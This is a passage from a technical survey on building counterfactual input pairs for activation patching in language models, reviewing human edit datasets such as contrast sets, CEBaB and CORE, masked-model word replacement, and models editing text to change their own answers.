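The parser's consistency score shows a problem with patching on such pairs. The parser almost always attached "with" to the same word before and after the edit. If a model gives the same answer to both inputs, the gap between the base and counterfactual runs is close to zero, and dividing a component's effect by that gap gives a meaningless score. A researcher can keep only the pairs that the model gets right, but then q contains only edits that the model already handles.

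Gardner and colleagues write that they "do not expect intuition, even of experts, to exhaustively reveal gaps". They add that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong near an example but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can write down every nearby input. Similarly, a component that behaves as predicted on a contrast set has been tested only on the inputs that the expert thought of.

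### Edits by crowd workers

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They gave each of 2,500 film reviews to two workers, who were asked to revise it so that it deserved the opposite label and stayed coherent, without making unnecessary changes. Kaushik and colleagues read every revision, rejected about 2%, and randomly kept one acceptable revision per review, which left 2,440 pairs.

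For SNLI, workers changed only one of the two sentences. Three other workers then checked whether the new label was right. 713 people took part, and edits by 518 of them are in the final data. Workers earned 65 cents per revision.

Classifiers trained on the original reviews did worse on the revised ones. The accuracy of a small recurrent network fell from 79.3% to 55.7%, and that of a simple word-counting classifier fell from 80.0% to 51.0%, about as good as guessing. BERT fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. BERT trained on all 500,000 SNLI examples scored 90.4% on the original pairs, but 54.3% when workers had revised the premise, the sentence that the other is supposed to follow from.

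The edits were collected as training data. The word "horror" predicts a negative review in the original data, but workers left it in place when they made a review positive. In the combined data it appears equally often with both labels, so it no longer helps a classifier predict the label. Trained on originals and revisions together, BERT scored 88.5% on original reviews and 95.1% on revised ones.

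The two editors of a review often changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues marked the positions each editor had changed and measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, which was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens, 16.2% for the longest reviews and 25.5% overall. If both editors changed the same number of words, an index of 25.5% means that about 41% of one editor's changes coincide with the other's. The published dataset contains only one edited version of each review, so a researcher who patches with these pairs will not learn whether a component would have responded to the other editor's version.

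### Favourite edits

Editors disagreed about where to make changes, but they repeatedly made the same kinds of change. Kaushik and colleagues found eight common patterns in the film reviews.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Recasting a fact as a hope | "is fantastic" → "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | putting "deep" and "realistic" in scare quotes |
| Inserting a modifier | "landscape" → "predictable landscape" |
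| Replacing a modifier | "captivating" → "mind numbing" |
| Inserting a phrase | adding "or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes" |
| Weakening with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" → "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Taking a different perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" → "some of the story makes sense" |
| Changing the rating | "3 stars" → "8 stars" |

The workers' vocabulary was narrower than that range suggests. When they made a review positive, the words they removed most often included "bad", "worst" and "waste", and the words they added most often included "great", "good" and "best". A component that only detects "great" and "bad" would respond to many of these edits, and a researcher could easily mistake it for one that represents the reviewer's opinion.

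The edits also leave traces that let BERT tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a patching experiment, the base input is usually an original text and the counterfactual is an edited one. A component that responds to signs of editing would then activate differently in the two runs and might appear to carry sentiment. Comparing two edited texts would reduce this risk.

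### When editors change only some of what matters

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) examines why training on human edits had helped in some studies and not in others. In its example, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. An editor can make the statement false by changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the edits contain no examples that would train a model to use the number.

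They show this with a small linear model. A label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example x has relevant features, whose connection with the label holds everywhere, and spurious features, whose connection may disappear in new data. Both kinds equal yμ plus random noise, where μ holds the features' average values for the positive class. A linear regression then learns the weights

w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ μ

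and gives weight to relevant and spurious features alike, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

An ideal edit reverses the label, moves every relevant feature to the average of the opposite class, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Suppose editors change one relevant feature but overlook another. With all averages set to 1 and the noise left out, the data look like this.

| Example | Edited relevant feature | Overlooked relevant feature | Spurious feature | Label |
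|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, positive | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Its edit | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Original, negative | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Its edit | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The edited feature matches the label in all four rows. The overlooked feature, though genuine, matches it in only two, as does the spurious one. The edits have removed both features' correlation with the label, and the regression gives both a weight of zero.

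Incomplete edits can be worse than no edits, depending on how much the editors overlook. Let a be the share of the relevant signal that they change, measured by squared length, and assume the relevant and spurious signals are equally strong. Joshi and He compare each model with an ideal one that uses all the relevant features and no spurious ones, on new data where the spurious features are uninformative. They state that incomplete edits do more harm than good if a is below about 0.767. That threshold looks too high. Calculated from their definitions, the squared error is 1/6 without edits and (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) with them, which are equal at a = 0.5. By this calculation, incomplete edits do more harm than good only if editors miss more than half of the relevant signal.

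Joshi and He found something similar in a real model, RoBERTa, which they trained on 1,400 SNLI examples at a time. When the training edits only inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. Training on the same number of unedited examples gave 69.3% on the negation edits. However, training on edits that replaced whole phrases transferred fairly well. With the number of examples fixed, adding more kinds of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset.

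The edits could also strengthen an existing false clue. In SNLI, a statement containing "no" or "not" is usually a contradiction, and Joshi and He found that this was true even more often when they included the human edits. On a test built to counter this clue, accuracy was 49.6% after training on the edits and 57.5% after training without them.

Patching involves no training, so these results don't carry over directly to components. Joshi and He did not test the following inference. If a component reads only features that editors leave unchanged, its value is the same on both texts, so M(x′) = M(x). Its contribution to the score, Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)), is then zero for every pair, however heavily the model relies on it. A head that compares the number of children in the two sentences would show no effect on any pair in which the editor changed only the verb.

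If editors change a feature only occasionally, averaging dilutes its effect, as it did with the masked language model that rarely proposed a plural. Joshi and He found that about 5% of the SNLI edits changed a number. Sorting the pairs by type of edit would show the effect of those edits more clearly, but it can't show the effect of a feature that nobody edited.

### Filling in the likeliest context

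An editor must also guess circumstances that the text does not state. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, examine what happens when an editor considers only the most probable circumstances.

In their example, a classifier has to judge whether a product review is helpful, and the reviewer's opinion of the product should make no difference. Half of the reviewers like the product. One in ten reviewers is sarcastic, and the rest are straightforward.

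| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

Suppose an editor gets a review with a positive tone and has to write what the same person would have written with the opposite opinion. If the reviewer is straightforward and likes the product (a 90% chance), the edited review should have a negative tone. If the reviewer is sarcastic and dislikes it (a 10% chance), the edited review should have a neutral tone. An editor who always assumes the more likely case never writes the neutral version. A classifier trained on these edits learns to treat positive-toned and negative-toned reviews alike but can still treat neutral ones differently.

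Mouli and colleagues prove that edits made in this way never constrain the classifier more than edits covering every possible context, and sometimes constrain it less. This is another coverage gap for patching. However many edits such an editor made, they would not reveal a component that separates positive from neutral reviews.

The argument is theoretical, and Mouli and colleagues did not measure how often human editors behave like this. Kaushik's workers did think of sarcasm, which is one of their eight patterns, but they used it to reverse reviews rather than to interpret them. The proposed remedy takes little effort, since whoever collects the edits can suggest several contexts to each editor or draw a context at random in proportion to its probability.

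### Giving editors suggestions

In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) tried to widen the range of edits by showing editors related text. They found this text with the search step of CORE's main system, which is automatic. That system searches millions of passages for ones that bear the opposite relation to the original, then gives words from them to GPT-3, which writes the edit.

They took 200 examples from MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI. One group of editors saw only the original sentences, while the other also saw three passages that the search found.

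| Editors | Overlap with the original (self-BLEU) | Edit distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 0.313 | 0.484 |
| With suggestions | 0.092 | 0.765 |

Dixit and colleagues conclude that the suggestions made the edits more diverse. As they describe the measures, both compare an edit with its own original. The results therefore show that editors with suggestions changed more of each sentence, but they don't directly show that the edits differed more from one another.

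The groups also contained different kinds of people. Crowd workers produced poor edits when they had the suggestions, so Dixit and colleagues replaced them with graduate students in computer science, according to an appendix. The students also had instructions not to rely on negations and antonyms. Their training or instructions could account for some or all of the difference, though the suggestions may well have helped.

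Even if suggestions work as intended, they have a drawback for patching. An edit that rewrites three quarters of a sentence covers features that a one-word edit would miss, but is also more likely to change something the researcher did not mean to vary.

### Testing claims about concepts

The edits described so far change whatever reverses a label. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) uses narrower edits to test claims about particular concepts. Workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable, changing what each review conveyed about the food, service, ambiance or noise while trying to keep everything else the same. In a simplified example from the paper, the original review is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To make the review negative about the food, an editor writes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." To hide the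 quality of the food, the editor leaves out the lobster.

With the edits, the collection grew to 15,089 texts. Of the 254 workers who took part, 183 wrote edits. Five people labelled each text for every aspect and gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most of the five labellers agreed that the aspect had the intended value.

The effect of a concept on a classifier N is then N(x′) − N(x), where x and x′ differ in one aspect. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT classifier's by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so service affected the classifier's ratings more than people's.

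Researchers can use this to check explanations. Several explanation methods look for a direction in a model's vectors that represents a concept, and use it to predict how the model's output would change if the concept changed. Abraham and colleagues compared these predictions with the measured effects. Most methods did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and runs the classifier on it. One of the better methods, INLP, removes a concept by deleting the directions from which a linear classifier could predict it. It matched the baseline in predicting the direction of the effects, but not their size. A method can evidently find a direction that correlates with "food" without capturing how the model uses information about food.

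The workers' labels show that an edit changed the intended aspect, and they would usually reveal a change in the other three, but they don't cover the rest of the text. In one pair, "this is a HOTEL restaurant" became "this is an extremely loud restaurant". The edit adds noise but also removes the mention of a hotel, so a component that responds to hotels would appear to respond to noise.

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) combined CEBaB's edits with activation patching. They copied a classifier, called the copy a proxy, and reserved part of one of its internal vectors for each aspect. They used three texts to train the part reserved for food.

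1. The proxy reads the original review, in which the food is good.
2. It also reads an unrelated review in which the food is bad, and its value for the food part replaces the value from the original review.
3. Training adjusts the proxy until its output after this replacement matches the original classifier's output on the human edit, in which only the food has become bad.

In this step, the human edit only supplies the target and is not an input to the proxy, so the proxy has to learn to keep information about food in the reserved part. A separate training objective keeps the proxy's ordinary predictions close to the classifier's.

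For a BERT classifier, the best earlier method predicted the effects of edits with an error of 0.74, while the proxy's error was 0.45. A simpler variant, which receives the change of concept as an extra input token, also reached 0.45. When Wu and colleagues trained that variant on real reviews roughly paired by matching aspects instead of on careful human edits, its error was 0.63, even though there were nearly four times as many pairs.

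However, the proxy is weak evidence of where the original classifier stores its information about food. Training put that information in the reserved part of the proxy, while the original may spread it over many components. Wu and colleagues suggest using the proxy in place of the original, since it is about as accurate. The explanation would then apply to the model in use, but this doesn't help a researcher who wants to understand an existing model.

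### Why free edits are hard to patch

CEBaB's edits show why researchers rarely patch ordinary components with human-written pairs. If punctuation marks count as tokens, the two versions of the lobster review line up like this.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Excellent | lobster | and | decor | , | but | rude | waiter | . |
| Edit | Terrible | lobster | , | excellent | decor | , | but | rude | waiter |

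The edited text has one more token, a full stop at position 10. If a researcher copies a head's output at position 8 from the edited run, the value computed at "rude" replaces the one computed at "waiter". The model's output may then change partly because the patch disrupted the part about the waiter, which the editor left unchanged.

One workaround is to match the words first, then copy the vector at "waiter" in one text to "waiter" in the other. A word that appears in only one version then has no partner, and these are often the words that make the intended change. A matched word also has a different position in each text, so its vector may encode the wrong position. Matching works best for light edits, and many of CEBaB's are heavy. The distribution of distances between originals and their edits, measured as a share of the longer text's characters, has one peak near 0.28 and another near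 0.77, where little text is left to match.

The other way is to patch at a position that every text has. Wu and colleagues always intervene at one fixed position, such as the last token in GPT-2. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), which also uses CEBaB, adds a short prompt about the aspect to the end of each review and takes the model's vector at the end of the prompt. Using a shared position makes texts of any length comparable. But by the last token, the model has already collected the relevant information from the review. Patching there can show that information about the food has arrived, but it doesn't test the heads that carried it from "Terrible".

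### What people contribute

Human editors forget features, favour certain words and write texts of awkward lengths. But they know what a change means, which neither edit distance nor probability measures. For example, a person can tell that "only slightly more intriguing" is faint praise. Gardner and colleagues therefore chose expert judgement over a formal distance.

Some evidence suggests that people pick out the words that matter. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, replaced words in film reviews with random ones before training a simple classifier. When they replaced the words that editors had changed, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on film reviews and about 29 on Yelp reviews, which the classifier had not seen in training. When they replaced the other words, accuracy fell by about 10 points on film reviews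 but rose by 1.5 on Yelp. The editors had apparently found words that keep their meaning outside film reviews. Words chosen by a model's attention weights did not show this pattern.

This doesn't contradict Joshi and He. Editors can be right about the words they change and still overlook others.

How well people understand a change also depends on the text. Workers nearly always agreed about whether a review praised the food. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), people checked edits that a language model had made to scientific papers. Their agreement, on a measure that allows for unbalanced labels, was 0.62 on whether an edit was plausible and 0.57 on whether it was minimal. It was only 0.20 on whether the edit affected the paper's soundness, where human judgement would be most useful.

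Direct comparisons of human and model edits mostly involve old models. Dixit and colleagues checked a sample of CORE's edits by hand and found that about 40% did not have the intended label, whereas Kaushik's team had rejected only about 2% of its workers' revisions. GPT-3 wrote CORE's edits in 2022, so their error rate is a poor guide to current models. The human edits relied more heavily than CORE's on a few words, such as "great" and "bad", which were much more strongly tied to a label in the human data.

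Newer studies tend to use people as judges or as a reference. *iFlip* (2026) reports that earlier automatic methods often changed only some of the mentions of a person or thing, or made edits that did not fit the context. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's edits with the words that people had marked as evidence for the original label. It measures what share of the edits fall on marked words, but not what share of the marked words are edited, because that would reward larger edits. A model could therefore get a perfect score by always changing a marked verb and never a marked number.

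## Replacements proposed by language models

A language model can propose edits far faster than a person. The simplest method, which dates from about 2020, is to hide one word and have a masked language model fill the gap. Masked models such as BERT are trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so they assign a probability to every token that might go there.

Researchers have mostly used these fillers to study whole classifiers rather than single components. They run the classifier on the original and altered texts and compare the outputs, which amounts to patching every component at once.

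### Hiding a word and sampling fillers

In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) measure how much a classifier's output depends on each word of a sentence.

1. Hide word i. The rest of the sentence is x₋ᵢ.
2. Run a masked model on x₋ᵢ to get the probability p(w | x₋ᵢ) of each possible filler w.
3. Draw 100 fillers from this distribution and put each one in the gap.
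4. Run the classifier on the new sentences, average its probability for the class of interest, and subtract the average from its probability on the original sentence.

In symbols, with f for the classifier's probability, this estimates

relevance of word i = f(x) − Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) · f(x₋ᵢ, w), summed over all fillers w

The masked model is therefore the proposal distribution q(x′|x). The formula is the earlier component score with the opposite sign and the whole network in place of one component. The method also suits patching, because swapping one word for another usually keeps the two texts aligned.

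Harbecke and Alt prefer replacing a word to deleting it because deletion breaks the sentence's grammar. For example, deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece" leaves "It's a". If a classifier treats ungrammatical text as negative, deleting almost any word from a positive review will lower its score, while deleting a word from a negative review will change little. The scores would then reflect the classifier's reaction to bad grammar.

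They used BERT to propose fillers for RoBERTa classifiers on three tasks, then compared the relevance scores with those from two cruder methods.

| Task | Correlation with deleting the word | Correlation with an "unknown word" token |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.25 | 0.21 |

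The choice of replacement clearly matters, although a low correlation between methods doesn't show which one is right. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the word "forced" had high relevance only when BERT proposed the replacements. Replacing "forced" with "warm" lowered the classifier's probability of a negative review to 0.0007, but replacing it with "cold" left the probability at about 1. An average hides this variation, so Harbecke and Alt also report the standard deviation across replacements.

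Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, developed nearly the same method. They measure the change in log odds instead of probability, and they sum over every filler with a probability above 0.00001 instead of sampling. This requires an average of 791 fillers per word. The scores correlate almost perfectly with those from summing over the full vocabulary of 30,522.

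On film reviews, words that people had labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced the word. Kim and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring words and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. It fell fastest for the words their method had picked, but this test is less convincing because the replacements in it also came from BERT.

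### Words that the context gives away

Replacements proposed by a language model tend to agree with the surrounding words. If the context reveals a property of the hidden word, most replacements will share that property, and the method will understate the property's effect.

*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) lists the replacements BERT proposed for each position in "good film, but very glum.", which the classifier rated positive with a probability of 98%. In 100 draws for each position, BERT restored "good" 34 times, the comma 84 times, "but" 87 times and the full stop every time. Because replacing the full stop never changed the input, its relevance was zero, and would have been zero even if the classifier had depended on it entirely.

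BERT's most common filler for "glum" was "bad", which lowered the probability of a positive review to 0.003. Compared with fillers like this, "glum" counts as evidence that the review is positive.

Harbecke argues that a word adds little information if the context makes it nearly certain. This is true of the information in the text, but the classifier may still rely on the word.

An invented example shows how large the understatement can be. The classifier gives the sentence "The acting is superb, the script is witty and the ending is wonderful" a 0.99 probability of being a positive review. The researcher hides "wonderful" and draws replacements either from a masked language model, which uses "superb" and "witty" as context, or from a list of adjectives common in reviews.

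| Filler | Probability of a positive review | Share of the masked model's fillers | Share of fillers from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, such as "great" | 0.99 | 90% | 30% |
| Neutral, such as "long" | 0.90 | 7% | 50% |
| Negative, such as "awful" | 0.40 | 3% | 20% |

With the masked model, the average probability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.07 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.40, or 0.966, so the relevance of "wonderful" is 0.024. With the list, the average is 0.827 and the relevance is 0.163, nearly seven times as large. In both cases, the classifier is the same and a negative adjective lowers its output by 0.59.

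This is the same dilution as in the agreement example, and sorting the fillers by sentiment would again recover the full effect. The researcher could also hide "superb" and "witty" to give the masked model fewer clues. The edit would then change three words, so the researcher could no longer attribute the effect to one of them.

A better masked model may make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews before using it to propose replacements. In one example, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They regard this as an improvement, since neither word expresses an opinion. But a model trained on film reviews will presumably fill the gap with "film" or "movie" more often, which would lower the scores whether or not the classifier uses those words.

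Harbecke measured a similar bias on the grammar task. BERT was trained mostly on grammatical text, so its replacements tend to repair faulty sentences but rarely break correct ones. For example, it can turn "John paid me against the book" into "John paid me for the book". Among sentences that the classifier labeled correctly and confidently, the words' relevance scores summed to an average of 1.89 in ungrammatical sentences and 0.30 in grammatical ones.

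Some difference is to be expected, because a sentence can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right. But deletion and the "unknown word" token gave the opposite pattern, with more relevance in the grammatical sentences, so the fillers must account for much of the result.

### Conditional and independent replacement

Researchers disagree about whether a replacement should depend on the context. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it should not. In their example, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half. The function outputs x₁ and ignores x₂.

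Suppose a function returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two inputs always match in the data. When both are 1, a replacement for x₁ drawn conditional on x₂ is always 1, so the output never changes and x₁ wrongly appears irrelevant. A replacement drawn independently of x₂ is 0 half of the time, so the average output falls from 1 to 0.5 and x₁ gets a relevance of 0.5.

Conditional replacement can also give credit to an input that the function ignores. Janzing and colleagues show this with Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be revealed. In their example, the function returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two inputs are always equal and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. Before we know either input, the expected output is 0.5. If we first learn that x₂ is 1, we know x₁ is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. If we already know x₁, learning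 x₂ changes nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is therefore the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25, whereas independent replacement gives it 0.

Janzing and colleagues would draw replacements without regard to the inputs that stay fixed. Their reasoning is causal and resembles the interventionist account of counterfactuals. They want to know what the function does when someone sets an input, and setting x₁ does not change x₂. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ comes from the process that produced the data, not from the function.

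Independent replacement produces inputs that don't occur in the data, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. This is harmless for a function written as a formula, but a neural network's output on such an input may have little to do with what it learned.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) describes a model at Facebook that predicts whether a change to a program will slow it down. Replacing the program's return value with the nonsensical "await 5" might stop the model from predicting a slowdown merely because the code looks odd, and a programmer would then wrongly blame the return value. To avoid this, Cito and colleagues use a masked language model to propose plausible replacements, then search for one that changes the prediction. The resulting explanations helped three software engineers and researchers tell correct warnings from false alarms in 86%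 of cases. This shows that the explanations were useful to those three people, but it is weak evidence that the explanations described the model correctly.

Replacing words in a text without regard to context seems to work badly. Kim and colleagues drew replacement words uniformly from the whole vocabulary and judged the resulting explanations inaccurate. Drawing words in proportion to their frequency was only slightly better. They judged the explanations largely by whether the highlighted words looked sensible, so the evidence is limited.

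I think Janzing and colleagues are right about what we should measure, and their opponents are right that nonsense text is a poor way to measure it. The list of adjectives in the sentiment example is a reasonable compromise, because the sentence stays grammatical and the replacement doesn't depend on the opinion in the rest of the sentence. The result may be an unusual review, such as "The acting is superb, the script is witty and the ending is awful", but it is ordinary English. But the researcher has to know which property to vary, as with a template.

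### Training the model on masked text

Another approach avoids choosing a filler. It leaves the gap visible and trains the model in advance to handle gaps.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that unfamiliar inputs are a problem because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. If a mask token never appeared in training, the model's response to it depends largely on things like its random starting weights. For a single trained model, they reject the common complaint that nobody can tell whether the missing word or the strangeness of the input caused the output to change, because the researcher removed the word and the output changed as a result.

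Their remedy is to add a second copy of every training example, keep only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the copy's tokens, and train the model to predict the original label. This raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

The training also made explanations score worse. One common test removes the words that an explanation marks as important and measures how far the model's confidence falls. With one search method, the fall was up to 24 points smaller after the new training. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made it easier to push the model's confidence to an extreme, so some of the explanations' apparent quality came from the gaps left by the removed words.

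They also compared ways of removing words from models without this training. When a language model filled the gaps, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method, which was either a mask token or a setting that stops the model attending to the missing words. They treat accuracy as a measure of how familiar the input is to the model. That seems to be a poor measure for language-model replacements, because they add new content that can change the right answer. A classifier could label the new text correctly and still be marked wrong against the old label.

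Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. During training, they masked half of each batch at rates from 0% to 100% and left the other half intact. Performance on ordinary text did not fall on any of 16 datasets. However, training took about twice as long, and the larger model sometimes failed to learn two of the synthetic tasks.

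As a check, Madsen and colleagues masked every word. A sensible classifier should still do at least as well as one that always picks the most common class. Ordinary models did worse, while models trained on masked text matched it. They also tested whether the models' internal vectors on masked text resembled those seen on similarly masked validation text. After training on masked text, the vectors almost always did. This kind of test can detect unfamiliar states, but passing it doesn't prove that a state is familiar.

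Masked training works well for someone building a classifier who wants to explain it later. It is less useful for studying the components of an existing model, because the extra training may change them. Masking also shows only that a component uses a word, not which property of the word it uses. A component that detects praise and one that detects long adjectives could both respond when "wonderful" disappears. Even after masked training, patching one component from a masked run into an ordinary run can put the network in an off-distribution state.

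### Rewriting whole sentences

Masked models usually replace one word at a time, which is too restrictive for many concepts. Later systems rewrite more of the text. Polyjuice (2021) makes small edits and lets the user control the kind of change. It isn't tied to one task, so it doesn't aim for a particular label, and people label the edited texts afterwards.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits are often unnatural or fail to change the label. Their system can turn a negative film review into a positive one.

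1. It picks out words for the things under discussion, such as "movie" and "plot devices", by matching the review against a database of everyday concepts.
2. It uses a version of GPT-2 that has had further training on positive sentences only.
3. It generates a new review from the opening of the old one, with a heavy penalty for leaving out any of the chosen words.

In one positive review, the reviewer had "unfortunately" rented a Dreamcast console to play a game but couldn't wait to buy the game for the PS2. An earlier system changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately", which left the review positive. The new system wrote that the reviewer "can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox", which reverses the opinion.

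Classifiers trained with these rewrites outperformed those trained with automatic small edits on almost every test. They also outperformed classifiers trained with human edits on most datasets that were not film reviews.

But a rewrite that works well for training can still be bad for patching. In rewriting a review of a *Wuthering Heights* adaptation, the system added praise for the director Jean Renoir, whom the original doesn't mention. A component that responds to famous directors would then appear to respond to sentiment. The rewrites also differ in length from the originals, so they are at least as hard to align as the human edits of restaurant reviews.

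### Models that edit text to change their own answers

Since about 2024, researchers have also asked large models to explain their own answers with counterfactuals. The model classifies a text, edits it in a way that should change the answer, and then classifies the edited text in a fresh conversation. The edit is valid if the answer changes.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested ten models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the percentage of valid edits for the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over three ways of asking.

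| Task | Models | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama, 1 to 70 billion parameters | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | Qwen, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama, 1 to 70 billion parameters | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | 51.4% | 93.6% |

The edits were fairly small. On a closeness scale where 1 means the text is unchanged, film reviews edited with the basic prompt scored 0.88 for the largest Llama model and 0.78 for the largest Qwen model. About half of the largest models' edits were to words that people had marked as evidence.

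Asking the model to list the important words first made its edits look more sensible, but fewer of them were valid. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, closeness rose from 0.78 to 0.89 and the share of edits on marked words rose from 54% to 60%, but the share of valid edits fell from 94% to 83%. Choosing a prompt by how sensible the edits looked would have favored the less effective one.

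An edit can be close to the original even when a smaller one would have worked. With text, there are too many possible edits to check. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using tables with only two to four columns. In one task, seven models used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers ran each model on all 1,920 combinations, so they knew the smallest change that would alter its answer.

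| Result | Asked for any counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid edits, income task | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Edits that were the smallest possible, all three tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When the models were free to make any change, they changed the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 made edits that always changed its answer, but on the three tasks they overshot the nearest valid point by 16%, 42% and 50% of the greatest distance in the dataset. When o3 was asked for the smallest change, its edits were usually too small to change its answer, and only about 40% were valid.

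The large edits weren't varied either. When asked to change a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million, o3 returned the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, regardless of the original house. Patching with such edits would leave a serious gap in the range of inputs tested. It would also confound the effects of different features, since the floor area and the numbers of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms could all change together.

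Unstable answers don't explain the models' failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for one Llama model, and 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording.

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, while the study of film reviews and sentence pairs found that model size mattered a lot. I think the results are compatible. The text study included very small models that could barely do the task. A model can also usually reverse a film review by replacing "dull" with "engaging", but to find the smallest change in a table, it has to identify the exact value, such as an age, at which its own prediction switches. Text edits can also be larger than necessary without anyone noticing, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked.

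*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) used a harder text task, in which models had to edit an input to reach a particular answer, for example by revising a maths problem so that the answer became 25. When seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were run on their own edits, they often failed to give the target answer. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the failure rates are probably out of date. Researchers still need to rerun the model on every proposed edit, but this takes little extra compute in a patching experiment, which runs the model on the counterfactual input anyway.

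### Rerunning a model with the same random draws

A language model normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities. If a researcher changes the model and generates a second text, some of the differences between the two texts will be due to chance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) removes this variation by using the same random draws for both texts.

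They rely on a known mathematical trick. Add a random number u(w), drawn from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to the logit of every possible word w, then pick the word with the highest total:

next word = the w that maximises logit(w) + u(w)

This picks each word with exactly the model's usual probability, but all the randomness comes from u. The researcher can keep u fixed, change the model, and see which word it picks. Here is an invented example for "The Louvre is in", before and after an edit to the model's weights.

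| Word | Random draw | Logit before | Total before | Logit after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Rome | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome" only because the logits changed. If the text already exists and nobody saved the random draws, the researcher can sample draws that would have produced it. At each position, they sample a total (logit plus random draw) for the word that actually appears, then totals no higher than that for the other words. They then subtract the logits from these totals to recover the draws, u.

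This works in the opposite direction from activation patching, because it starts with a change to the model and produces the second text. So it can reveal side effects of an intervention.

Ravfogel and colleagues used MEMIT, a method that edits a model's MLP weights to change a fact, to move the Louvre to Rome in GPT-2 XL. They then regenerated continuations of Wikipedia sentences that had no particular connection to the Louvre. The new texts differed from the old by about 10–15% in edit distance. If the edit had changed only what the model wrote about the Louvre, nearly all of them would have stayed the same.

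On 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris, the edited model wrote "Rome" in only 54.6% of cases. Other details changed too. In one text, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. Changing one word alters the context for every later word, so small differences accumulate.

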